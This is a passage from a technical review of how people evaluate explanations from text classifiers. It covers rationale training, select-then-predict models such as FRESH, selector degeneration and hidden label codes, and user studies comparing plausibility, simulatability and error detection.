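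Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat with transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. Such a study would ask people to choose between a transformer's explanations with and without training on human rationales, shown side by side. Researchers have continued to train attention on human rationales, though. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) did so with individual words in the same year as Strout and colleagues, and Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study the same idea in BERT in *BERT, are you paying attention?*

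The closest study is *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for training a classifier together with a component that highlights the words behind its decisions. Five annotators assessed highlights from four methods and from human annotators on 50 randomly chosen test items from SST, a collection of short texts from film reviews. All the highlights for an item covered the same number of words. However, all four methods had used human rationales in training, so the study had no equivalent of AT-CNN.

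AA-FP, one of the versions trained on human rationales, apparently learned nothing from them that showed up in its highlights. Those highlights come from a fixed formula, with no adjustable parameters, that measures how strongly each word affects the prediction. In another version, DLM-FP, a separate transformer learns to reproduce the human rationales. Chan and colleagues scored how well each version's ranking of the words matched the rationales, with 100 as a perfect match. DLM-FP scored 85.80 and AA-FP scored 47.60, while a version of AA-FP that never received the rationales scored 48.13.

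The annotators rated how well the highlights fitted the predicted label, on a scale from 1 to 5. DLM-FP averaged 3.96, AA-FP 3.26 and the human rationales 4.00. This agrees with Strout and colleagues' findings and suggests that a transformer with enough human rationales can highlight words about as convincingly as people do. But the annotators agreed only slightly with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa (the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for groups of raters) of 0.16. The evidence is also weaker than that from the 166 full reviews, because it comes from 50 short texts.

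Chan and colleagues also asked the annotators to guess which of two labels the model had predicted. With highlights from a method called A2R+P, the annotators were right only 41.2 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. A2R+P's highlights matched the human marks well, but the model often predicted the wrong label, so the highlights supported one label and the model predicted the other. AT-CNN's misclassified reviews show a similar pattern. Strout and colleagues could not have observed it in their main experiment because they had removed every misclassified review.

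Many researchers who train models on human rationales skip human judges and measure how much the model's highlights overlap with human marks. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, argue that a human study would be redundant because judges would only compare the highlights with their own idea of a good rationale, which is what the annotators had already written down. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, assume that 99,125 rationales from cancer pathology reports are all highly plausible because specialists marked them. They measure explanations by how much of the marked text the model picks up.

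Strout and colleagues argue instead that people should judge a machine's explanation directly, because it can differ from a human one and still justify the label well. They cite an earlier comparison by Dong Nguyen, in which human evaluations of explanations correlated only moderately with automatic measures. The film reviews also support their view, because Zaidan and colleagues told their annotator not to mark everything. A model that highlights a good sentence the annotator left unmarked loses points for overlap, but a human judge would have no reason to penalize it. Conversely, A2R+P had high overlap but received the lowest human rating of the four methods, 2.97 out of 5.

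Human judges are also needed to tell whether an improvement is large enough to notice. Resck and colleagues used the same film reviews and found that training DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on rationales raised the match between its highlights and human marks by 0.50 points on a 100-point scale. They also report this as a relative gain of 4.39 percent, which implies a rise from about 11.4 to 11.9. A Mechanical Turk worker seems unlikely to notice that difference.

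Many current language models explain an answer in their own sentences instead of highlighting the input, which partly changes the question. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) analyses people's choices between such written explanations and finds that correctness, plausibility and completeness are among the best predictors of which one they prefer. The study compares explanations from different language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1, but does not compare models trained with and without passages that people marked. Researchers still ask people about extracted passages. In *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026), people see text and image rationales from tweets about disasters and try to assign them to the right class. This tests whether a rationale gives enough information to identify the label,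 whereas Strout and colleagues' workers already knew the label.

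## How do people rate models that read only the text they select?

A select-then-predict model classifies from its selected text alone, whereas the three sentences that Strout and colleagues showed their workers were only part of the basis for each decision. In the main user study of select-then-predict models, people who read only the selected part of a film review chose the right label 92 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when they read a random passage of the same length. In a harder reading task, the selected text was barely more useful than a random passage.

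### Learning what to select from labels alone

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for online beer reviews, whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. One network, the *generator*, reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. It then draws a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each other word. A second network, the *encoder*, receives only the selected words and predicts the rating. The training data has no human-marked rationales. For a review that gives a beer's look five stars, the model should select a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

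Write *x* for a review of *l* words, *y* for its true rating on a scale from 0 to 1, *z_t* for the mask's entry for word *t*, and *enc(z, x)* for the encoder's prediction. For a single rating, the cost of a mask is

*cost(z, x, y) = [enc(z, x) − y]² + λ_1 (z_1 + … + z_l) + λ_2 (|z_2 − z_1| + … + |z_l − z_{l−1}|)*

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty for every selected word, and the third is a penalty for every switch between selected and unselected text, which favours phrases over isolated words. In a ten-word sentence, a mask that selects three neighbouring words in the middle has two switches, while one that selects three scattered words can have six. Lei and colleagues set *λ_2* to twice *λ_1*, so the penalties are 7*λ_1* and 15*λ_1*. If *λ_1* is 0.0003, which is within the range they used, the penalties are 0.0021 and 0.0045. Their encoder's average squared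 error on full reviews was about 0.009, so scattered words must noticeably improve the prediction to offset their penalty.

Training aims to minimise the average cost over all the masks that the generator might draw. With about 145 words, the average review has more than 10^43 possible masks, far too many to add up. The usual way of training a network fails too. It works out how a small change in each of the network's numbers would change the error, but a slightly higher probability for one word usually leaves the mask as it was, and the error with it. Lei and colleagues therefore used a version of REINFORCE, a method that estimates the *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the numbers, from a few sampled masks:

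*gradient ≈ average of cost(z, x, y) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ*

Here *θ* stands for the generator's parameters and *p(z | x)* for the probability it gives to a mask. Training moves *θ* against the gradient, which makes each sampled mask less likely in proportion to its loss. A mask with a loss of 0.02 becomes less likely four times as fast as one with a loss of 0.005, so over many samples the probability shifts towards masks with low loss.

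The estimate is right on average but varies widely from one sample to the next. It is based on a few masks out of an enormous number, and each mask gets only one loss value. If a mask contains a telling phrase and six useless words, that value doesn't show which words helped. The encoder is also still learning, which Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call a "chicken and egg" problem, because the generator needs a competent encoder to learn which words matter, and the encoder needs good selections to become competent.

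*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) trains its model without REINFORCE. For each word, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 instead of flipping a coin, then transforms it with a smooth formula that depends on two learned numbers, *a* and *b*. It stretches the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, a word gets exactly 0 about 16 percent of the time and exactly 1 about 21 percent of the time. Because the formula is smooth, training can calculate how a small change in *a* or *b* would affect the error. Training can also target a chosen share of selected text. The selection is not always all-or-nothing, because some words get a value between 0 and 1 and reach the classifier at reduced strength.

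Both teams tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence discusses. They counted how many of the selected words came from sentences about the right aspect. All the models selected 13 or 14 percent of the words for appearance and 7 percent for each of the other two aspects.

| Selected words from the right sentences, in percent | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
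|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator trained with REINFORCE (2016) | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Differentiable masks (2019) | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

Both selectors clearly beat the attention model, although none of the three had learned from human rationales. This is some evidence that selection works better than weighting, but the test is easy. For example, any word in a sentence about smell counts as correct, even if it gives no indication of whether the reviewer liked the smell. Nobody asked people what they thought of the selections.

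### Training the parts separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents a three-stage method called FRESH. Its classifier reads only selected text, as in earlier methods, but is trained separately from the part that selects the text.

1. *Score.* Train an ordinary classifier on full texts, then use it to give every word an importance score. Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of score. One was BERT's attention weights and the other was based on gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in a word's vector.
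2. *Select.* Keep a fixed share of each text. This can be either the highest-scoring words wherever they stand or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
3. *Classify.* Train a new classifier on the selected text only, and use it for all predictions.

The attention weights from the first stage would be a doubtful explanation of the first classifier. In a network like BERT, each word's vector also carries information from the words around it, so a high weight on "acting" may reflect something at the other end of the review. Jain and colleagues can still use these weights because the selected text is meant to explain the new classifier, which receives only the selected words and never processes the rest. This classifier could use only the words it received even if the second stage chose passages at random, though it needs good scores to be accurate.

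That also makes the guarantee easy to meet, so a FRESH model has to be judged by how well it classifies. Jain and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers for a label that are right with the share of that label's cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On film reviews, the best FRESH version scored 0.94 with 30 percent of the text, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read everything. On SST, whose texts average only 17 words, the score fell from 0.90 with the full text to 0.81 with a fifth of the words.

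Jain and colleagues also rebuilt the 2016 design with BERT. On SST, five runs that differed only in their random starting points scored between 0.47 and 0.84, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The rebuilt model needed a search over 20 combinations of *λ_1* and *λ_2*, and many of these led it to select the whole text or nothing at all. With BERT, the differentiable masks also tended to select everything or nothing and usually scored even lower, so the success on beer reviews did not carry over. Jain and colleagues suggest that replacing a word's vector with zeros, as that method does, may work poorly with transformers.

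### What people could tell from the selected text

For their user study, Jain and colleagues took 100 test items from each of two tasks. One task uses the film reviews that Strout and colleagues also used. In the other, MultiRC, the reader gets a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and has to decide whether the answer is true. In one item, the question is what the only difference is between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image, and the proposed answer is that they are exactly the same. A useful selection has to include the part of the passage explaining that a reflection is reversed.

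Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each selection without the rest of the text. They chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the text was to read and understand from 1 to 5. Unlike Strout and colleagues' workers, they didn't know the label, so they did the classifier's task. An item counted as correct if the majority chose the right label.

| Text shown | Films: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
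|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | .99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | .87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, unbroken | .92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | .69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | .87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| 2016 design, unbroken | .88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | .57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| 2016 design, scattered | .84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random, unbroken | .84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | .65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
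| Random, scattered | .65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

Readers shown random passages from the film reviews answered correctly 84 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test reviews average almost 800 words, so a 30 percent passage has about 240 words and usually contains an opinion. The other methods should therefore be compared with 84 percent rather than 50. Readers answered correctly on 8 more reviews out of 100 with FRESH, and on 15 more with human rationales. If the answers for FRESH and for random passages are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for FRESH's advantage runs from about −1 to 17 points, so this gain is uncertain.

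On MultiRC, FRESH beat random passages by only 4 points, which could easily be chance. It fell 18 points short of the human rationales, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The unbroken passages from the 2016 design seem to have been no help. About 57 percent of the test items share the more common label, so a worker who always gave that answer without reading would have done as well. A single missing sentence can make a MultiRC question unanswerable, while a film reviewer's opinion tends to show in many places.

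Unbroken text often mattered more than the method used to choose the words. When text was selected at random from film reviews, replacing scattered words with an unbroken passage of the same length raised accuracy from 65 to 84 percent and readability from 2.07 to 3.80. Readability was higher for unbroken text in every comparison, and accuracy was higher in all but one. Jain and colleagues call this a strong preference for unbroken rationales, though the workers rated each text separately and never chose between two.

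The ratings were a poor guide to how much a selection helped people answer correctly. On MultiRC, people who read passages from the 2016 design were slightly more confident than those who read FRESH's, but got 12 fewer items right. On film reviews, workers rated that design's passages easier to read than the human rationales, but answered more accurately with the human rationales.

The study can't show whether people prefer selection to weighting, because nobody rated a soft attention display such as AT-CNN's highlighted sentences. Ratings of this kind may not be able to answer that question anyway. When FRESH selects words directly by attention score, its rationale is exactly the words that a soft display of the first-stage classifier would highlight at the same length. People shown only those words would have no reason to rate one explanation above the other. The explanations differ in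 that FRESH's final classifier reads only the selected words, while the first-stage classifier reads the whole text.

### Does the selected text explain the decision?

The guarantee covers only the classifier. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why it selected a passage, and that they don't clearly understand how the classifier uses it. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) goes further and questions what is interpretable about such a model if its selector is not.

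*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* uses an invented film review to show that the selected text can hide the reason for a decision. A selector has learned to treat the word "Iran" as a sign of a negative review. When it finds "Iran", and only then, it selects the word "disappointed" from elsewhere in the text. The classifier therefore learns to predict a negative label from "disappointed". A reader would find that word convincing, and it is the only word the classifier used, but the decision depended on "Iran".

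Knowing which text a select-then-predict model's classifier used can still be useful, because a reader has good reason to distrust a prediction based on an irrelevant passage. But if the passage leaves out sensitive information, such as a person's gender, the selector may still have used that information to choose the passage, even though the classifier didn't read it there.

The selector can also signal the label through which words it picks, regardless of their meaning. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* describes a selector that picks the first word of a text if it predicts a positive label and the first two words if it predicts a negative one, so the classifier can recover the label by counting words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls such cases *degeneration* and notes that punctuation or position could also serve as the code. Joint training can reward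 this because a one-word code is short and predicts the label well.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* controls the text that the selector leaves behind by adding a network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Training penalises the selector if that network does well. A selector that picks only the first word or two would be penalised because it leaves nearly all the evidence behind. Another method, REAL-X, adds noise to the masks so that the classifier can't adapt too closely to patterns in the selector's choices. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) reports that REAL-X still leaks and claims the first solutions with a theoretical guarantee. Its method selects pieces of the input step by step without access to the full input, so the selector can't encode evidence from parts it hasn't seen.

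FRESH removes much of the incentive for a code, since its selector gets no reward when the new classifier succeeds. The user study is a further check because people don't know any private code. When they label 92 percent of film reviews correctly from the selected text, the text must contain real evidence. This check would expose the selector that picks one word or two, but it would miss the "Iran" case, because people who saw "disappointed" would also answer "negative".

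A more radical answer is to let the model classify the full text first. *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal for a *predict-select-verify* model, which makes a prediction and then builds up a rationale until the rationale alone leads to the same prediction. The selector then no longer controls what the classifier reads. However, the rationale is also no longer guaranteed to contain all the text the original prediction used, and that guarantee was what made hard selection attractive.

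### Selecting whole paragraphs

Most of these models select words, while RA-CNN and AT-CNN weight whole sentences. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) had models select whole paragraphs. They collected about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and trained models to predict which articles of the European Convention the applicants said a state had violated. The models read the numbered paragraphs that state the facts and were meant to select about 30 percent of them. For example, a paragraph about a beating by police officers suggests a violation of the ban on torture, but one about where the applicant was born supports no allegation.

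The penalty for switches did not help when the units were whole paragraphs. Each paragraph makes sense by itself, and the relevant ones may be far apart. Chalkidis and colleagues had more success with a new constraint, *singularity*, which requires the selected paragraphs to support better predictions than a random selection does.

A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. The researchers took the same number of the model's top-ranked paragraphs from each case, and on average 53.6 percent of them matched the expert's choices, compared with 35.1 percent of random paragraphs. A model that learned from the paragraphs cited in the court's own decisions reached 51.4 percent, so this noisy form of human guidance brought no advantage. The models also made some plainly misguided selections, treating mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for torture allegations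 even without concrete evidence.

These figures measure agreement with one expert. Chalkidis and colleagues didn't have the resources to ask people to rate the selections. The expert noted that part of the text he marked could be enough to justify an allegation, so a selection that misses half of that text might still convince a lawyer.

The court model also weakens the guarantee. Before selecting paragraphs, it passes their vectors through two layers that mix information between paragraphs, so a selected paragraph's vector can contain information from unselected ones, as Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge. FRESH avoids this by giving its classifier only the selected words and computing new vectors from them.

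### Newer ways to find a rationale

Some recent work does without a trained selector. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, start with a finished classifier and search for the best mask for one text at a time. Each word has a mask value *m* between 0 and 1, and the classifier receives the mixture

*m × word + (1 − m) × blank*

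where the blank is a filler that the classifier has learned to ignore. The search adjusts the values so that the classifier is confident when it sees the unmasked words and unsure when it sees only the others. It also keeps the selection small and pushes neighbouring words towards similar values, which produces connected passages.

On the film reviews, this method matched human marks better than the other general-purpose explanation methods in the comparison. Its advantage was largest for whole passages, where a passage counted as found if its overlap with the human one was more than half of the text the two cover together. The method's F1 score was 0.163 and the next best was 0.125, both of which are low. The search can take two to three minutes per text with BERT. The method doesn't train a selector and classifier together, so they can't develop a shared code. But the original classifier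 read the whole review, so there is no guarantee that it relied only on the text the mask selects.

Dai and Goebel keep the select-then-predict design and address the chicken-and-egg problem with a teacher model. They train a large model to select and predict, then train smaller models to imitate its selections and predictions while also learning from the labels. On another collection of film reviews, the large model classified 91.2 percent correctly using about a tenth of the text, compared with 91.4 percent using all of it. Training with the teacher raised the smallest model's accuracy from 86.3 to 89.2 percent, above the 87.7 percent it reached with the full text and no teacher.

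Dai and Goebel did not compare the selections with human marks, and they argue that agreement with people is the wrong test. They think a rationale should show which parts of the input matter for a prediction according to patterns in the training data, which need not match human knowledge. Their example is a model that, like the invented pneumonia classifier, relies on a hospital's name. They defend the name as a rationale because the model does rely on it. They therefore judge a selector by how accurate the predictions are when it may select only a fixed share of the text.

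Dai and Goebel are right that an overlap score would penalise the hospital's name, and human judges probably would too. But their accuracy test would miss a different problem. The selector that picks one word for positive reviews and two for negative ones would do extremely well on it, since it needs almost no text and loses no accuracy. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that selectors can learn hidden codes like this, and they expect imitation of a validated teacher to make this harder. They also consider studies with human users a valuable step before anyone relies on these models in practice. A study like Jain and colleagues' would expose the code, because readers can't tell from the first word of a review whether the reviewer liked the film.

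## What do human ratings of explanations measure?

The result of a human evaluation can depend heavily on which task researchers choose. Strout and colleagues asked people which highlights better supported a label they already knew, while Jain and colleagues had people work out the label from the selected text. Researchers also ask people to rate an explanation on a scale, guess what the model predicted, or mark the important passages in advance for comparison with the model's choices.

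*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* used two of these tasks to test the same explanations. People saw 20 images from tweets about disasters, with all but the quarter that a method had selected as most important hidden. One method made its selections with the help of words that people had marked in the tweets, and the other did not. Ten people who saw the first method's selections picked the correct class, out of five, 74 percent of the time. Another ten people, who saw the second method's selections, did so 62 percent of the time. Then all 20 people saw both selections together with the correct class, and chose the one that was more helpful for deciding the class. They chose the first method's selection 81 percent of the time.

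Both tasks favour the same method, but it led by 12 points in correct answers and by 62 points in preference. A choice records which explanation a rater prefers but not by how much, so a slight but consistent advantage could win nearly every comparison. Similarly, we can't tell from RA-CNN's 72 wins to AT-CNN's 34 how much more a reader learns from RA-CNN's sentences.

| Task | What people see | What a high score shows |
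|---|---|---|
| Choose between two explanations | Text, label and both explanations | One explanation seems more convincing than the other |
| Rate an explanation | Text, label and explanation | The explanation seems convincing or clear |
| Guess the true label | Only the rationale | The rationale contains evidence for the label |
| Guess the model's output | Text and explanation, or a new text after studying explanations | People can predict the model, or at least this output |
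| Mark passages in advance | Text and usually the label | The model selects what people would select |

### What does a preference reward?

Suppose two classifiers label a film review as positive and highlight the same three sentences of praise. The first relied on those sentences, but the second relied on the director's name. Anyone judging the two explanations sees the same text, label and highlights, so even a careful judge has no basis for rating them differently. Judges can assess only how well the highlighted text supports the label, so a model gets the highest rating by highlighting the best argument in the text, whether or not it used that argument.

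Asking raters about faithfulness directly does not solve the problem, because their ratings probably still measure plausibility. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, five people rated a hate speech classifier's highlights on 40 posts. One of their scales, from 1 to 5, was for faithfulness, and the instructions asked whether the prediction would be likely to change without the highlighted words. The raters saw only the post, the highlights and the predicted label, so they had to guess. Running the classifier without those words would have answered the question.

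Faithfulness also seems to play little part in people's choices between written explanations. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, researchers trained a model to predict people's preferences between explanations of mathematical and logical answers from the explanations' scores on 12 attributes. They then estimated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. They did this for two collections of preferences and four sets of scores, three from language models and one from the researchers, and listed the five most influential attributes each time. Correctness is in all eight lists, completeness in seven, plausibility (defined as sounding right regardless of truth) in five, and faithfulness in one. However, none of the scorers could see how the models had computed their answers, so the faithfulness scores may have been too poor to predict anything.

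The preference task is more troublesome when the model is wrong. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, describes a negative film review that a classifier labelled positive. The ten words that most influenced its prediction included "quentin" and "clint", which it associated with positive reviews because of the texts in its training data. Suppose a second explanation highlighted a stray compliment from the review instead. People asked which highlights better supported "positive" would presumably pick the compliment, although the two names would be much more useful for understanding the error. If they saw the correct label, "negative", they would prefer highlights of criticism, which the classifier failed to act on.

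Clear instructions may make ratings of explanations depend a little less on whether the model was right. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had students rate explanations from 1 to 7 and told them to give high ratings to explanations that showed the reasons for a prediction, right or wrong. Ratings averaged 4.44 for explanations of a text classifier's correct predictions and 4.12 for explanations of its wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people can apparently set aside whether the model was right, but they may still be unable to recognise its real reasons.

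### Can people work out the label?

An explanation is less likely to succeed on appearance alone when people must guess the label from it without seeing the rest of the text. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this task to find out how much text people need. Select-then-predict models usually favour short rationales, partly because people are assumed to understand them more easily. Shen and colleagues built a model that selects a set percentage of the text, and took 100 film reviews that it had classified correctly. They showed Mechanical Turk workers between 10 and 50 percent of each review, chosen either by the model or at random, and asked them to judge the sentiment of the full review. No worker saw the same review twice.

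When workers saw 10 percent of a review, they were right 61 percent of the time with the model's selections and 63 percent with random ones. The difference is too small to show that the model's selections did harm, but they evidently didn't help. At 40 percent, the model's selections were clearly better. Workers' F1 score on negative reviews was 0.80 with the model's selections and 0.70 with random ones, and on positive reviews it was 0.81 and 0.71. Shen and colleagues suggest that people need to see about 40 percent of a review to have most of the information they need, whereas most earlier studies of these reviews showed 10 to 30 percent.

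A classifier can evidently work from fewer words than a reader needs. In one of the paper's examples, the selection includes "life-affirming" but drops the "not" before it. A reader who sees only the selection cannot recover the missing word.

Three sentences from a 32-sentence review also make up about a tenth of the text. But Strout and colleagues' workers judged complete sentences highlighted within the whole review, so they could check the context. The result for masked reviews therefore suggests that RA-CNN's sentences might have helped much less on their own, but it doesn't mean that there were too few of them.

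### Can people predict the model?

Researchers call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Asking people to guess the model's output, including its mistakes, tests their understanding of the model more directly than asking them for the true label.

Nguyen had 445 online workers guess how a small neural network had classified film reviews. Each worker saw a review with 10 or 20 highlighted words, and the instructions included cases in which the network was wrong. The workers guessed correctly 52.2 percent of the time when the highlighted words were random, and 86.8 percent of the time when the highlighted words were those whose removal, one at a time, most reduced the network's confidence.

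Nguyen compared these guesses with an automatic test that deletes words from a review, most important first, until the prediction changes. On average, the test deleted 68 percent of the words when the order was random, compared with 6 percent when the order was based on removal. Random highlights therefore did far worse than the others on both measures. The two measures matched much less closely for individual explanations. The correlation between the share of words deleted and the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.08 and 0.28 in size, depending on the type of prediction, and a finer measure based on confidence gave 0.15 to 0.37. In a second task, about religion, the correlation was in the wrong direction for one group of posts. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, though many researchers would call them weak. A deletion test can apparently identify a bad method, but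 it is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation will help a reader.

The workers did worse when the network was wrong. With ten words highlighted by the removal method, they guessed correctly on 92 to 93 percent of the reviews that the network had classified correctly, but on 78 to 85 percent of those it had misclassified. When the network is right, a worker can ignore the highlights, read the review and give the obvious answer. On one group of correctly classified posts about religion, random highlights worked as well as the removal method's, with workers guessing correctly 66 percent of the time with random highlights and 65 percent with the removal method. Correct predictions are therefore a weak test of an explanation, and Strout and colleagues' main comparison included only correct predictions.

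A misleading explanation can score well on this task even when the network's prediction is wrong. Most workers who saw "quentin" and "clint" highlighted guessed the output incorrectly, although those words had influenced the network. Highlighting a stray compliment instead would probably have led them to guess "positive", which would have counted as a success.

Hase and Bansal avoided this by having people predict the model's output for texts whose explanations they had not seen. In one test, people studied 16 examples with explanations and then made predictions for other texts. In the other, *counterfactual simulation*, they saw a text, the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the text. For example, a model had labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced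 "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes. One explanation showed that "funny" and "moment" accounted for most of the positive score, which suggested that the label would stay positive, and it did. For this example, explanations from two of the methods raised the number of correct predictions from three out of six to five.

Half of the model's predictions in the experiment's first test were wrong, so nobody could do well at predicting its output by giving the true label. People made every prediction once without explanations and once with them. On sentences from film reviews, they were right 62.7 percent of the time without explanations. The five explanation methods changed this by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The uncertainty was about 9 to 13 points in either direction, so the experiment, with only 32 students, could have missed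 a useful effect. One method did raise accuracy on tables of personal data, by 11 points.

The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. On the film sentences, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't rule out a relationship. But any relationship appears to be small, so a researcher who collects only ratings would learn little about whether people understand the model.

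*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) tested whether explanations helped people edit reviews to make a classifier less confident. Some participants saw highlights during a training phase before they edited. Common highlighting methods for BERT did not improve their results over no explanation, but word scores from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT did. Highlights may contain too little information about what a model will do next, because each highlight describes one review, while the word scores describe a word's effect across all reviews.

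Neither Nguyen nor Hase and Bansal compared models trained with and without human rationales. The workers' preference doesn't show whether RA-CNN's sentences help people predict RA-CNN's outputs better or worse than AT-CNN's sentences help them predict AT-CNN's.

### Whose marks count as correct?

Collecting new human judgements for every new explanation costs money, and the results are hard to reproduce. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) therefore had people mark the relevant parts of texts and images in advance, so that researchers could score later explanations against the same marks. The marks work as a fixed standard only as far as people agree on them.

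People who label hate speech often disagree about which words justify their labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* measures agreement as the number of words that two annotators both marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The average was 0.35 for English posts and 0.67 for Portuguese comments about politicians. In one English post that attacks refugees and liberals, two annotators marked "illegal" but not "idiot", and both called the post hate speech. The third marked "idiot" but not "illegal", and called the post merely offensive. The different marks seem to reflect different readings of the post rather than just carelessness.

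The usual solution is to keep only the words that most annotators marked, which leaves six words in this post. A model trained on majority marks selected exactly these six and would get a perfect F1 score. Another model, trained on the share of annotators who marked each word, selected all nine words that anyone had marked. Its F1 score would be 0.80, because three of those words count as errors even though at least one annotator considered them important. The researchers propose keeping the shares instead of taking a majority vote, and scoring models on how well their word weights fit the shares.

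Ratings of finished explanations vary too. For a post mocking girls who join the Boy Scouts, the five raters scored the plausibility of the highlights 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average of 2.8 doesn't show that two raters found the highlights quite good and one found them irrelevant.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, raise an objection that would apply even if all annotators agreed. A mismatch between an explanation and human marks may mean that the explanation is poor, but it may also mean that the model is inaccurate or reasons differently from people. In those cases, a faithful explanation should differ from the marks, so a high overlap would suggest that the explanation is unfaithful.

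### Do explanations help people catch errors?

One practical reason to explain a prediction is to let people overrule it when it is wrong. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether explanations help people do this, using comments from Wikipedia discussions. They first had 54 people say whether each comment was toxic. Another 480 people then estimated whether under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more of the 54 had said yes. Each group saw the comments alone, with a model's prediction, with the model's highlights, or with both.

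The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong. The model was right on only 37.5 percent of the comments in the study, while people without help were right on 54.4 percent. If the model had been more accurate than the people, an explanation could have improved their answers simply by persuading them to agree with the model.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Agreement with the model |
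|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model more often, but adding highlights changed neither agreement nor accuracy. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a five-point gain in accuracy, so a big benefit is unlikely. Among people who saw the prediction, highlights reduced the time per comment from about 12 seconds to 10.

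Highlights on their own also changed the kind of mistake people made. The share of estimates that were too low rose from 27.6 to 35.3 percent, while the share that was too high fell from 17.9 to 13.3 percent. The model highlights only text it classifies as toxic and often leaves mild comments unmarked, so people may have assumed that comments without highlights were harmless. Carton and colleagues also tried highlighting only the most toxic passage or only toxic keywords, but neither significantly changed accuracy.

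Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments on three datasets with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the system did better than either people or the system alone, but the explanations did not increase this improvement.

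The two studies had conflicting results on whether explanations make people more likely to follow a model's advice. Carton and colleagues' model gave much worse advice than the system in the other study, and the tasks differed, so either difference could explain the conflict. But explanations did not lead to better decisions in either study. This matters for any model trained to produce convincing rationales, because its rationales may support a wrong label as convincingly as a right one. RA-CNN's sentences tended to do so in the few reviews that both networks got wrong.

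Written explanations may do better than highlights on some tasks. In *BiasX* (2023), a study with more than 450 participants, written explanations helped people recognise subtly toxic posts. A sentence can state what a post implies when there is no toxic word to highlight, as is often the case with subtle insults.

### Should people be the test of an explanation?

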